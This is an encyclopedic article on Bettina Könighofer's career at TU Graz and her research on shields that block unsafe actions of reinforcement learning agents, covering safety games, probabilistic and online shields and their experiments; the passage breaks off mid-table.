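# Bettina Könighofer: career and research on safe reinforcement learning

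## Who is Bettina Könighofer, and how did her career develop?

Bettina Könighofer is a computer scientist and assistant professor of Formal Methods and Machine Learning at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) in Austria. She researches the safety of AI systems that learn from experience and is best known for her work on shields, components that stop such systems from taking unsafe actions while they run. According to the speaker biography for her lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (2026), this work was among the first to provide formal safety guarantees for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

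### The ideas behind her work

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Baustädter (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a TU Graz article on Könighofer's research, gives the example of a robot that delivers parcels in a building where people work. An engineer can send the robot through the corridors a thousand times without seeing a collision, but it could still hit someone on the next trip. With formal methods, the engineer writes a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, states the requirement in logic (the robot never hits a person) and uses software to check every situation possible in the model. The software produces either a proof or a sequence of events that leads to a collision. This check is difficult because the number of situations can be very large. Baustädter also describes a drone that learns to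 fly through a small, clearly defined course, for which the calculation has to cover billions of states.

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions earn rewards by trying them. The parcel robot tries different routes, earns a reward when a parcel arrives, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The method works well in games such as chess and Go, where a bad move at worst loses the game, but trial and error is dangerous in a corridor full of people. In their 2025 overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, her former supervisor Roderick Bloem and three colleagues point out that reinforcement learning lacks safety guarantees both while the agent is learning and after it goes into use.

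A shield applies formal methods to the learning robot without verifying everything the robot has learned. Engineers write a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen, and software computes the shield from the specification and a model of the environment. When the robot proposes to turn a corner, the shield checks whether the move is safe. If someone is standing there, the shield blocks the move or substitutes another. Otherwise the robot makes the move it proposed. On her ISEC staff page, *Bettina Könighofer*, she describes her main research question as how to prove correctness for systems too complex to verify formally. Shields are her answer.

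### Degrees and early research in Graz

Könighofer holds a BSc, a Dipl.-Ing. (an Austrian master's-level engineering degree) and a Dr.techn. (a doctorate in technical sciences). Her staff page does not list subjects, dates or thesis titles for these degrees, and her speaker biography covers only the doctorate.

She did her early research in Bloem's group at the Institute of Applied Information Processing and Communications (IAIK). Bloem had joined the institute as a professor in 2008, with research interests in repairing faults and in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of systems that keep responding to inputs from their environment. Reinhard Posch founded IAIK in 1986. It was renamed the Institute of Information Security (ISEC) on 1 January 2025 (ISEC, 2025). It has more than 60 researchers and is the largest university institute for security and privacy in Austria, according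 to ISEC's *We love information security*. Its staff helped to discover Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors. Formal methods is one of its four research areas, which explains why a specialist in the safety of learning systems works at an institute for information security.

TU Graz's research portal lists Könighofer as an assistant on two projects that Bloem managed. DIAMOND, an EU project on diagnosing and correcting errors in system designs, ran from January 2010 to December 2012. RiSE (Rigorous Systems Engineering), funded by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), ran from March 2011 to August 2019. These are the projects' dates, so she may have joined either one after it began.

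Bloem coordinated RiSE, a national network with partners in Linz, Salzburg, Vienna and at the research institute IST Austria. The partners wanted to use formal methods to help designers write correct code from the start, instead of checking finished designs. One of the partners was Thomas Henzinger of IST Austria. Könighofer published a paper with him on fairness in automated decisions in 2025, long after the network had ended.

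Synthesis takes that goal furthest, because software constructs the system directly from the requirement. Most of Könighofer's early papers are about synthesis. The earliest entry in the online bibliography *Bettina Könighofer* is a 2012 workshop paper on synthesising robust systems with a tool named RATSY, and a journal article on robust systems followed in 2014. In this work, a robust system still behaves reasonably when its environment breaks the designers' assumptions. A 2013 paper was about constructing several Boolean functions, the yes-or-no logic inside a circuit, from a single proof. Another, in 2014, was about synthesising synchronisation, the coordination that keeps parallel parts of a program from interfering with one another.

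The shield came out of this research on synthesis. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed it in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware designs too complex to verify. One of the colleagues was Robert Könighofer, who also worked on DIAMOND and RiSE and whose dissertation, *Satisfiability-based methods for controller synthesis*, is in the TU Graz library's *Dissertationen* collection. He and Bettina Könighofer are easy to confuse in author lists that print only initials.

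Bettina Könighofer began teaching in 2015, before she had her doctorate. She has taught the bachelor's course Logic and Computability since then, and she teaches the parts of the graduate course Model Checking that cover formal specifications, temporal logic (a logic for statements about what happens over time), synthesis and game theory.

In 2018 she also contributed to a paper on the formal verification of masked hardware, presented at the EUROCRYPT conference in Tel Aviv. A chip that encrypts data can leak its secret key through its power consumption. Masking counters this by splitting each secret value into random parts, so that an attacker who measures one signal learns nothing about the whole. But real circuits have glitches, which are brief signal changes that occur because some inputs arrive before others. A glitch can momentarily combine the parts and expose the secret, so the paper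 included glitches in its analysis. This work belongs to the institute's traditional field of security, which deals with attackers, while her main research is on safety, which deals with dangers from the system's own behaviour.

### The date of her doctorate

Sources give conflicting dates for Könighofer's doctorate. Baustädter writes that Könighofer published the first approach to provably correct machine learning "in her doctoral thesis in 2018", and TU Graz (2026) gave the same date in a press release two months later. Her speaker biography dates the PhD to 2020 and names Bloem as supervisor.

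Of the two years, 2020 is better supported. The result described in the university's articles appeared in a 2018 conference paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which Könighofer and five co-authors published at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Könighofer (2019) credited the result to that paper in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, her slides for a talk in Prague in April 2019. The articles probably treated the paper and the later thesis as one work. The biography is also the only one of these accounts that gives the year of the degree itself.

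No catalogue entry for the thesis has turned up to settle the matter. The TU Graz library's list for 2020, *Dissertationen*, has no entry under her name, and her online bibliography includes no thesis, so neither gives its title. Since the library's list may be incomplete, the missing entry is weak evidence against 2020.

### From Lamarr Security Research to the faculty

Before she joined the faculty, Könighofer led the TrustedAI group at Lamarr Security Research, a non-profit research centre in Graz. TU Graz and SGS, a large inspection and certification company, opened the centre in 2020 to work on information security and trust in digital products. They named it after Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-born film actress who patented an early method for secure radio transmission, according to their announcement on the science news service idw. Stefan Mangard, the head of IAIK, and Martin Schaffer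 of SGS led the centre.

Könighofer's biography does not give the date she started working there. She evidently kept her ties to the university in these years, because *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) lists IAIK as her affiliation. The paper surveys runtime enforcement, a field of techniques, including shields, that make a system obey a formal specification while it is running.

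Könighofer became an assistant professor in 2023, according to her biography. ISEC lists the appointment among its highlights of 2022, possibly because the institute announced it before she started. ISEC's notice, *New Assistant Professor*, gives her title as assistant professor for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which differs from her current title, and credits her with founding the institute's Trusted AI group. The group was already running in 2022, when Stefan Pranger joined it as a doctoral student.

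Pranger has become one of her most frequent co-authors. He did research at the institute as a master's student and had co-written four papers by the time he started his doctorate. ISEC's *Stefan Pranger* describes him as the main developer of TEMPEST, a tool that constructs shields automatically. In July 2024, Könighofer's *Trusted AI at TU Graz* (2024) presented the group's themes as safety, accountability, explainability, robustness and fairness, a wider range than the collision-avoidance problems usually associated with shielding.

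### Courses, conferences and grants

Könighofer's newest course is equally broad. In the summer semester of 2026 she ran Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, whose weekly schedule appears in ISEC's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (SS 2026)* (2026). After her introduction, six guest lecturers covered their specialities, among them Pranger on shielded reinforcement learning, Konstantin Kueffner on fairness and Laura Nenzi on proving properties of neural networks. From May, students working mostly in pairs presented recent research on subjects that included norm-compliant reinforcement learning and attacks on large language models.

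She has also taken on a larger role in running her field's conferences. In September 2025, she and Hazem Torfah of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden chaired the programme of the *25th International Conference on Runtime Verification* (RV 2025) in Graz, which covered methods for checking systems as they run. She also joined the programme committee for the 2026 conference (RV 2026, *Committees*).

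A year later, Graz hosted the conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design, where she had published in 2013 and 2014. She was programme co-chair with Bruno Dutertre of Amazon Web Services. In the preface to the *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, Dutertre and Könighofer (2026) report that the conference received 224 submissions, far more than in a typical year, and that the committee accepted 70. The conference developed around the verification of hardware and other computing systems. The 2026 call for papers explicitly added the verification of AI systems that learn from data and the use of AI to improve formal methods.

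In her funded projects, Könighofer has moved from assistant to manager. TU Graz lists her as a project manager for her part of three current ones:

| Project | Funder | Period | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral AI | FWF | October 2024 to September 2029 | Combining AI that reasons with explicit rules and AI that learns from data |
| Driven Molecules | FWF | June 2025 to May 2030 | Using AI to assemble molecules |
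| SPRING | EU | March 2026 to February 2030 | Training doctoral researchers in the resilience of large infrastructure |

Bilateral AI is an Austrian Cluster of Excellence, a large research programme shared by several institutions, and Könighofer is one of its five project managers at TU Graz. Driven Molecules is the project furthest from hardware, where her methods originated. Oliver Hofmann coordinates it, and he, Könighofer, Pranger and Bernhard Ramsauer published a paper on safe and efficient molecular assembly at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. SPRING is a doctoral network under the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which funds researcher training.

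In June 2026, Könighofer won her largest personal grant, one of the FWF's new ASTRA Awards for advanced postdoctoral researchers. Each award provides around €1 million for a five-year project. The FWF made 18 awards in the 2026 round, in subjects from mathematics to theatre history. Könighofer and the physicist Anna Galler were the first two winners at TU Graz, and Könighofer's award was the first for her institute, ISEC, according to its *FWF ASTRA Award for Bettina Könighofer* (2026).

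Her project, SEAL, is part of the Bilateral AI cluster and will extend shields from preventing accidents to enforcing ethical and legal rules and explaining decisions. The FWF intends the award to help researchers establish an independent profile and qualify for senior academic posts. Könighofer is three years into her assistant professorship, and the funding will last into the next decade.

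## What is a shield, and how did she and her co-authors apply it to reinforcement learning?

Könighofer and her co-authors designed the first shields in 2015 to correct hardware outputs, and adapted them to reinforcement learning two years later.

### Shields for hardware

Engineers who want to be certain that a circuit is correct can use model checking, which searches every state the finished design can reach, or reactive synthesis, which constructs the design from a specification. Both can fail on complex designs. Bloem and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a design may have too many states to search, and that a company cannot check a bought-in component without its source code. Synthesis requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself.

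Their alternative was to guarantee only a few critical rules and leave the design unverified. They used the example of a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may rely on car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, but the critical rules are short:

- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
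- The green light never jumps from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

A shield that enforces the rules on simultaneous green lights and emergency vehicles needs only three logic gates. It passes on the highway's green signal unless an emergency vehicle is coming, and the farm road's green signal unless an emergency vehicle is coming or the highway has green. The rule against green jumping straight from one road to the other requires memory, because the shield has to track which light was green a moment ago. To test the shield, Bloem and colleagues put a bug in a controller that made green jump straight to the highway if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment. The shield showed red on both roads for one step and then let the controller continue.

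The software computed this shield from the rules alone, so the shield works with any controller for that crossing. But a shield that kept both lights red forever would also obey the rules, so the group required minimum interference, meaning the shield changes an output only when necessary and as little as possible.

The time needed to compute a shield depends on the rules, not on the design it protects. Bloem and colleagues measured this time for a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which component may use a shared data connection. It ranged from 0.1 seconds for one rule to about four minutes for a set of four. For three of the nine sets they tried, the computation ran for more than an hour without a result.

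After an error, the shield also has to return control to the system. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues defined two kinds of shield that do this in a longer journal article in 2017. One kind, the k-stabilizing shield, may deviate from the system's output for at most k consecutive steps after each wrong output, counting the step with the error. An output is wrong if it allows the environment to force a violation, even a later one.

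Suppose a faulty controller turns both lights green and in the next step outputs green for the highway only. If the shield corrects this by giving only the farm road green, it must deviate from the controller again in the next step, because green may not switch directly from one road to the other. Showing red on both roads is better, because the shield can then accept the controller's next output and deviates for one step instead of two.

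For some specifications, no limit k exists. In 2016, Könighofer, Laura Humphrey, Robert Könighofer and Ufuk Topcu proposed admissible shields, which guarantee recovery in the fewest possible steps wherever such a guarantee is possible. Elsewhere, an admissible shield chooses the correction that could end the deviation soonest if the system cooperates. In 2015, synthesis had failed on three sets of rules after running for over an hour, because no k-stabilizing shield exists for them. The newer method produced admissible shields for all three in between 45 seconds and about 13 minutes.

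### From human operators to learning agents

In the second half of the 2017 article, a person controls a drone by choosing its next waypoint. Before each choice, the shield gives the operator a list of safe waypoints. Under one rule, the drone must leave a restricted zone within two time steps. Once it has spent two steps there, the shield removes the waypoints inside the zone from the list, and the display shows the reason.

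A reinforcement learning agent also chooses one action at a time, so it can take the operator's place. Könighofer developed this idea with Bloem, Topcu and Mohammed Alshiekh, her co-authors on the journal article, and with Rüdiger Ehlers of the University of Bremen and Scott Niekum. Alshiekh, Niekum and Topcu were at the University of Texas at Austin. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) appeared online in August 2017 and at a conference in 2018. It combined the guarantees of synthesis with the ability of reinforcement learning to improve performance when nobody knows the best behaviour in advance.

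Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn to save energy, but nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level. The safety specification is that the tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

Engineers also write an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that contains only what matters for safety. In the tank's abstraction, water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The abstraction does not include energy use.

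Software combines the specification and the abstraction into a safety game, a two-player model in which the agent tries to avoid unsafe states and the environment tries to force the agent into them. The tank's game has 602 states. Its solution is a shield that stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve lets water in for at least three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore raise the level to 100, which the specification forbids. When the water gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

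### How the software finds the safe actions

The software solves a safety game by working backward from the unsafe states:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which, for each action of the agent, the environment has some move that leads into the set.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing.

In symbols, let D₀ be the set of unsafe states, and let δ(s, a, e) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and the environment makes move e. Each round then computes

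Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every a there is an e with δ(s, a, e) ∈ Dᵢ}.

The states left outside the final set form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. An action is safe if the agent remains in this region however the environment responds. The time needed to compute the region grows only linearly with the size of the game, but the game can be very large.

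*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 overview article, gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. In the part shown here, the drone can fly north or east, but a southwest wind may push it northeast on either move. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building. To obtain an absolute guarantee, the calculation ignores how likely a gust is and treats the wind as an opponent.

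| Drone's cell | Action | Cells where the drone can end up |
|---|---|---|
| 4A | North | 4B or 5B |
| 4A | East | 5A or 5B |
| 3A | North | 3B or 4B |
| 3A | East | 4A or 4B |

In cell 4A, the wind can turn either action into a crash at 5B. The first round therefore adds 4A to the dangerous states, although a drone there has not hit anything. This makes flying east from 3A unsafe, because the drone could end up in 4A. Cell 3A becomes dangerous only if flying north can also lead to a dangerous cell. The second and third rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

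Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield built this way blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out. The safety guarantee holds only if the real environment behaves as the abstraction allows.

### Before or after the agent's choice

The 2018 paper describes two places for the shield. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both use the same safety calculation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) explains that both types come from the same maximally permissive strategy, which allows every action compatible with staying safe.

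Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm, but its corrections can bias what the agent learns, according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Post-shielding can also protect an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

The bias comes from the way the agent assigns rewards. Suppose a drone chooses east, the shield sends it north, and the flight earns a reward. If the agent credits the reward only to east, it learns something false about both directions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore have the agent use the reward to update its estimate for north, the action the drone actually took. For east, they offer two options:

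- **A penalty.** The agent learns that east is a bad choice here without ever crashing. It may still choose east later, because nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.
- **The same reward.** The agent may come to regard east as a good choice, since choosing it results in a successful flight north.

In either case, the shield has to stay in place after training.

In the paper, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. This respects the agent's preferences and lets it learn about several actions in one step.

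The evidence on penalties is mixed. In one of the 2018 experiments, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. But in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention improved learning in tests on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone. Replacing unsafe actions, the equivalent of post-shielding, did best on average across five learning algorithms, ahead of masking. Their tasks involved continuous movement, whereas the 2018 result came from a grid with four possible moves, so the better choice may depend on the task.

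### The experiments of 2018 and 2025

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings, one of which had two versions. They ran all the simulations on an ordinary desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Do not crash, or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
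| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Do not crash | 0.6 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | Do not hit a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
| Submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | Not given | No violations, unchanged performance |
| Hot water tank | Do not overflow, run dry or switch the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Optimal policy reached sooner |

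The car and the submarine used deep reinforcement learning. The car's network received its position and heading, while the only input the shield needed was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the 9×9 grid, the researchers also trained an agent with large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield, and it never reached the maximum reward.

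These results showed that a small shield could protect a neural network without anyone having to analyze the network. But the tasks were simple, and in both grids the abstraction matched the environment exactly. Könighofer and her co-authors wrote that the main downside of their method was that it needed a model of which actions are unsafe.

The 2025 article uses newer tools to repeat the comparison. An agent controls a drone that delivers packages in a grid with buildings and a second drone. It receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each step, and a larger penalty for each safety violation. The article uses the tool TEMPEST to compute a pre-shield on the assumption that the second drone tries to collide with the first. The guarantee therefore holds however the second drone behaves.

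They trained agents with and without the shield for about 120,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs. The shielded agent never violated safety and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many violations.

The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone, so the increase in speed is expected here, but not in every problem. In *Seaquest* the shield did not improve performance, and the 2025 article warns that a restrictive shield can slow learning by preventing useful exploration.

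### Was the work the first of its kind?

When Könighofer joined the faculty, ISEC claimed too broadly that her research had been the first to provide provable correctness guarantees for deep learning systems. Guy Katz and colleagues had presented Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of deep neural networks, in July 2017, a month before the shielding paper appeared online.

Reinforcement learning with formal guarantees also existed before shielding. In 2015, Min Wen published a method with Ehlers and Topcu, who both later co-wrote the shielding paper. The method starts with a strategy that permits many correct behaviours and uses learning to find the best-performing one. Alshiekh and colleagues explain in the shielding paper that this method, unlike shielding, does not work when a neural network or similar approximation replaces an exact table of values.

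Fulton and Platzer made a rival claim at the same 2018 conference. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, they called their method the first approach toward provably safe reinforcement learning. They proved a controller safe with a theorem prover, software for constructing and checking mathematical proofs, and then restricted a learning agent to the actions covered by the proof. They tested this on a simulated car following another car. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary learning produced a policy that crashed from 10,644 of 12,848 starting positions. The restricted agent's policy never crashed, but it usually fell so far behind that it lost the car in front.

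*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits Fulton and Platzer with developing similar ideas independently. It also places shielding within supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham set out that theory in 1987, decades before shields were introduced.

The evidence better supports the claim in Könighofer's biography for the Scala Workshop (2026), which says "among the first" and refers only to deep reinforcement learning. Fulton and Platzer used a table of values in their experiments, while Alshiekh and colleagues used deep networks in two of theirs.

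The 2025 article is less reliable on which paper came first. It cites the 2017 journal article as the one that introduced shields for reinforcement learning, but that article contains no reinforcement learning and leaves the shielding of learning systems to future research. The 2025 article also dates the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018 but omits the 2018 paper from its reference list, so its citation of the 2017 article is probably a mistake. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the 2018 paper for shielded reinforcement learning.

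That paper lists its six authors alphabetically, so Könighofer's fourth place does not indicate her share of the work. The 2017 journal article lists her first and the other six authors alphabetically, which suggests that she led it. In the acknowledgements of the 2025 article, she and her co-authors thank Chao Wang and Robert Könighofer for their work on the initial formulation of shields, and Ehlers for his "great contributions" to shields for reinforcement learning.

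## What happens when the environment is random or no model of it exists?

The shields of the 2018 paper treat the environment as an opponent, so they guard against unlikely accidents as strictly as likely ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows why this can be too strict with the example of sensors, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. Assuming that they never fail is too optimistic, but assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. A drone likewise cannot rule out every collision with other aircraft if they behave very irregularly, and no shield can be computed when no action is completely safe.

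In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Nils Jansen, Könighofer, Sebastian Junges, Alexandru Serban and Bloem therefore designed shields that limit the probability of a violation. Jansen was at Radboud University in the Netherlands and Junges at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The same five published an invited paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, at a conference on concurrency theory in 2020. Jansen and Junges also co-wrote the 2025 overview article.

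### Calculating the risk of an action

A probabilistic shield needs a model that includes probabilities, such as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions and the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In the drone grid described earlier, for example, flying north from cell 4A might lead to 4B with probability 0.95 and into the building at 5B with probability 0.05.

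In the 2025 version of the method, engineers choose a number of steps h, called the horizon, and a risk limit ε. The shield allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, assuming the agent takes the safest available action at every later step.

Let xₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe. For every other state, x₀(s) = 0 and

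xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The risk of a particular action a is the same sum without the minimum, and the shield compares this number with ε. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Suppose the building in this grid fills only cells 5A and 5B, and each move carries the same 0.05 risk of a gust. From 4A, flying east always causes a crash and flying north causes one with probability 0.05, so x₁(4A) = 0.05. From 4B, the drone can fly north without risk, so x₁(4B) = 0. A drone in 3A that flies east reaches 4A with probability 0.95 and 4B with probability 0.05, so its risk over two steps is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.0475. A shield allows this move if ε = 0.05 and blocks it if ε = 0.03.

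The horizon is finite because even a very unlikely event will almost certainly happen at some point if the agent runs forever. Without a horizon, the shield would be almost as strict as an absolute one. Jansen and colleagues also used a finite horizon because errors in the model accumulate as the software predicts further ahead. Engineers can set h to the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery.

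Sometimes every action's risk exceeds ε. The shield then needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest action. The 2018 version avoided this problem with a relative limit. It allowed an action if δ times its risk was no greater than the risk of the safest available action, for a chosen δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action could be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always met this limit, so at least one action was always allowed.

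### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the relative version on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned how the ghosts behave by observing them in small mazes.

A full model of one of the larger mazes would have about 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot may be present or eaten. But the dots affect only the score, and leaving them out reduced the model to about 10¹² states. The software then analysed one ghost at a time, looking only ten steps ahead, and combined the results. The table shows how often the agent won during 300 training games.

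| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent still never won. Three or four ghosts can encircle the player, and a shield with a ten-step lookahead detects this too late. The learning agent was very simple, which partly explains the poor results without a shield.

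In a second test, the agent drove a forklift in a warehouse with narrow corridors. The researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where all the vehicles meet. Shielding eight crossings raised the success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more made little further difference.

### How small risks add up

The shield judges each action separately, so an agent can take an acceptable risk again and again. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a chain of four steps. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which has no risk, and action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The probability of disaster over all four steps should be at most 0.1.

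When the agent considers B, the shield calculates the risk as if the agent will choose A from then on. That risk is exactly 0.1, so the shield allows B. It repeats this calculation at each step and allows B every time. An agent that always chooses B therefore fails within the four steps with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, which is more than three times the intended limit.

Könighofer and her co-authors acknowledge this weakness and compare their rule with two alternatives:

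- **Allow B only if the agent has not used it before.** This satisfies the limit, but such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also restrict the agent because of past risks that turned out well.
- **Never allow B.** This works in the example, but in other environments it can block every action even though a safe policy exists.

They kept their rule because it follows the same principle as absolute shields, which allow any action after which the agent can still meet the specification. For absolute safety, this guarantees that no violation ever happens, but with a limit above zero, it guarantees only that a sufficiently safe way to continue exists, which the agent might not take.

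### A proof that shields must compromise

In May 2026, Junges returned to the problem in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, written with Linus Heck of Radboud University and Filip Macák, Roman Andriushchenko and Milan Češka of Brno University of Technology. Könighofer was not an author. The paper proves that, for any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always keep the risk within that limit and also leave every sufficiently safe policy unchanged.

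Their proof uses a small example, which can be pictured as two rooms. A coin toss sends the agent into the left or the right room. In each room it can choose a harmless action or one that always ends in disaster, and the total probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room, whether left or right, meets the limit. A policy that takes it in both rooms always ends in disaster.

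The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent has entered. Blocking the disastrous action there may interfere with a policy that meets the limit, but allowing it in both rooms lets the third policy fail every time.

Heck and colleagues therefore proposed several compromises. One, the optimistic shield, adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far and permits only the safest actions once the total would exceed the limit. In the four-step chain, it would allow B only once, because the first use adds 0.1 and a second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, bringing the total to 0.19, which is over the limit. But this shield assumes that the agent would have acted safely on every path it did not take, so it fails in the two-room example.

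The pessimistic shield is based on the worst case for those other paths. It guarantees that the limit holds, but in experiments it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield. Saturated shields fall between the two. They guarantee the limit and cannot allow any other policy without breaking it. In the two-room example, one such shield allows the disastrous action on the left and blocks it on the right.

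The group has no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly for every MDP. They build toward one gradually, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. The software then adds choices the agent has made or tried to make, and checks after each addition that the total risk stays within the limit. It can take these choices from old records or collect them while the agent runs.

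In one test, an agent delivered packages by drone with a risk limit of 20%. Without a shield, it crashed 24% of the time. A shield that permitted a fixed amount of extra risk at each decision did not change this rate. An absolute shield eliminated crashes but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. The shield built while the agent was running allowed 54% of them and kept the risk at 16%. Its main drawback was that it used about 430 MB of memory, compared with 2 MB for the absolute shield.

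Another solution, used in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), is to divide the risk limit among the steps in advance. The total risk then stays within the limit if the risk estimates are correct. But an equal division can be too strict. In the four-step chain, each step would have a limit of 0.025, so the shield would never allow B, although using it once is acceptable.

### A drone in the wind

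The 2025 article also tests how much risk a learning agent should be allowed to take. The agent has to deliver a package by drone without hitting a building, and in every cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. Könighofer and her co-authors computed shields with a horizon of 20 steps and three risk limits, and compared agents using these shields with an agent that had none.

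| Shield | Route the agent learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings | Most violations |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Faster learning and higher reward than the other two agents |
| ε = 0 | All the way around the building | Fewest violations, lower final reward |

A small allowance worked best because it excluded the most dangerous routes but kept the useful gap between the buildings open. This result comes from one small grid, and the best value of ε will differ from task to task. As in the four-step example, ε limits the risk the shield calculates at each decision, not the risk of the whole flight.

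The group computed these shields with TEMPEST, a tool that Pranger, Könighofer and two colleagues presented in 2021. It can build several kinds of shield for probabilistic environments. Users describe the environment in PRISM, an established language for such models, and do not need to know how the tool works internally. A companion package, tempestpy, is for use with Python, the language of much reinforcement learning software.

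### Computing the shield during operation

The shields in Könighofer's earlier papers had to be computed before the agent started, which generally meant analysing every action in every state. Most of this work was wasted if the agent never visited most of the states. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, including Martin Tappler, proposed computing the shield while the agent is running.

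In their example, a service robot drives along a corridor. It has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the software can analyse the next choice in the meantime. The software builds a small MDP that covers the possible movements of other robots during that time and calculates the risk of each direction. If another robot turns before the first one arrives, the software can update the result.

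The group tested the method on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing snake towards apples and must avoid collisions. Whenever the agent's snake entered a corridor, the software analysed the next crossing. The analysis always took less than a second with a horizon of up to 17 steps. With 20 steps, it averaged less than a second and took about three seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds.

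For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues note that preparing the shield for the largest *Pac-Man* maze took six hours. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it shows the advantage of ignoring states that never occur. In 100 games after training, the shielded agent won 96 and the unshielded agent won 54.

Online shielding is not guaranteed to finish its analysis in time, so the agent must be able to wait safely. The method is also unsuitable for tasks that require a decision at every moment, because they leave almost no time for analysis between decisions.

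In an extended version of the study, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) examined whether an agent learns to be safe by training with a shield. They trained neural networks to play the game and then tested them with and without the shield. In some versions, the agent also received a penalty for every action the shield blocked. The table gives the results for an agent trained to take risks by cutting off its opponent.

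| Training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
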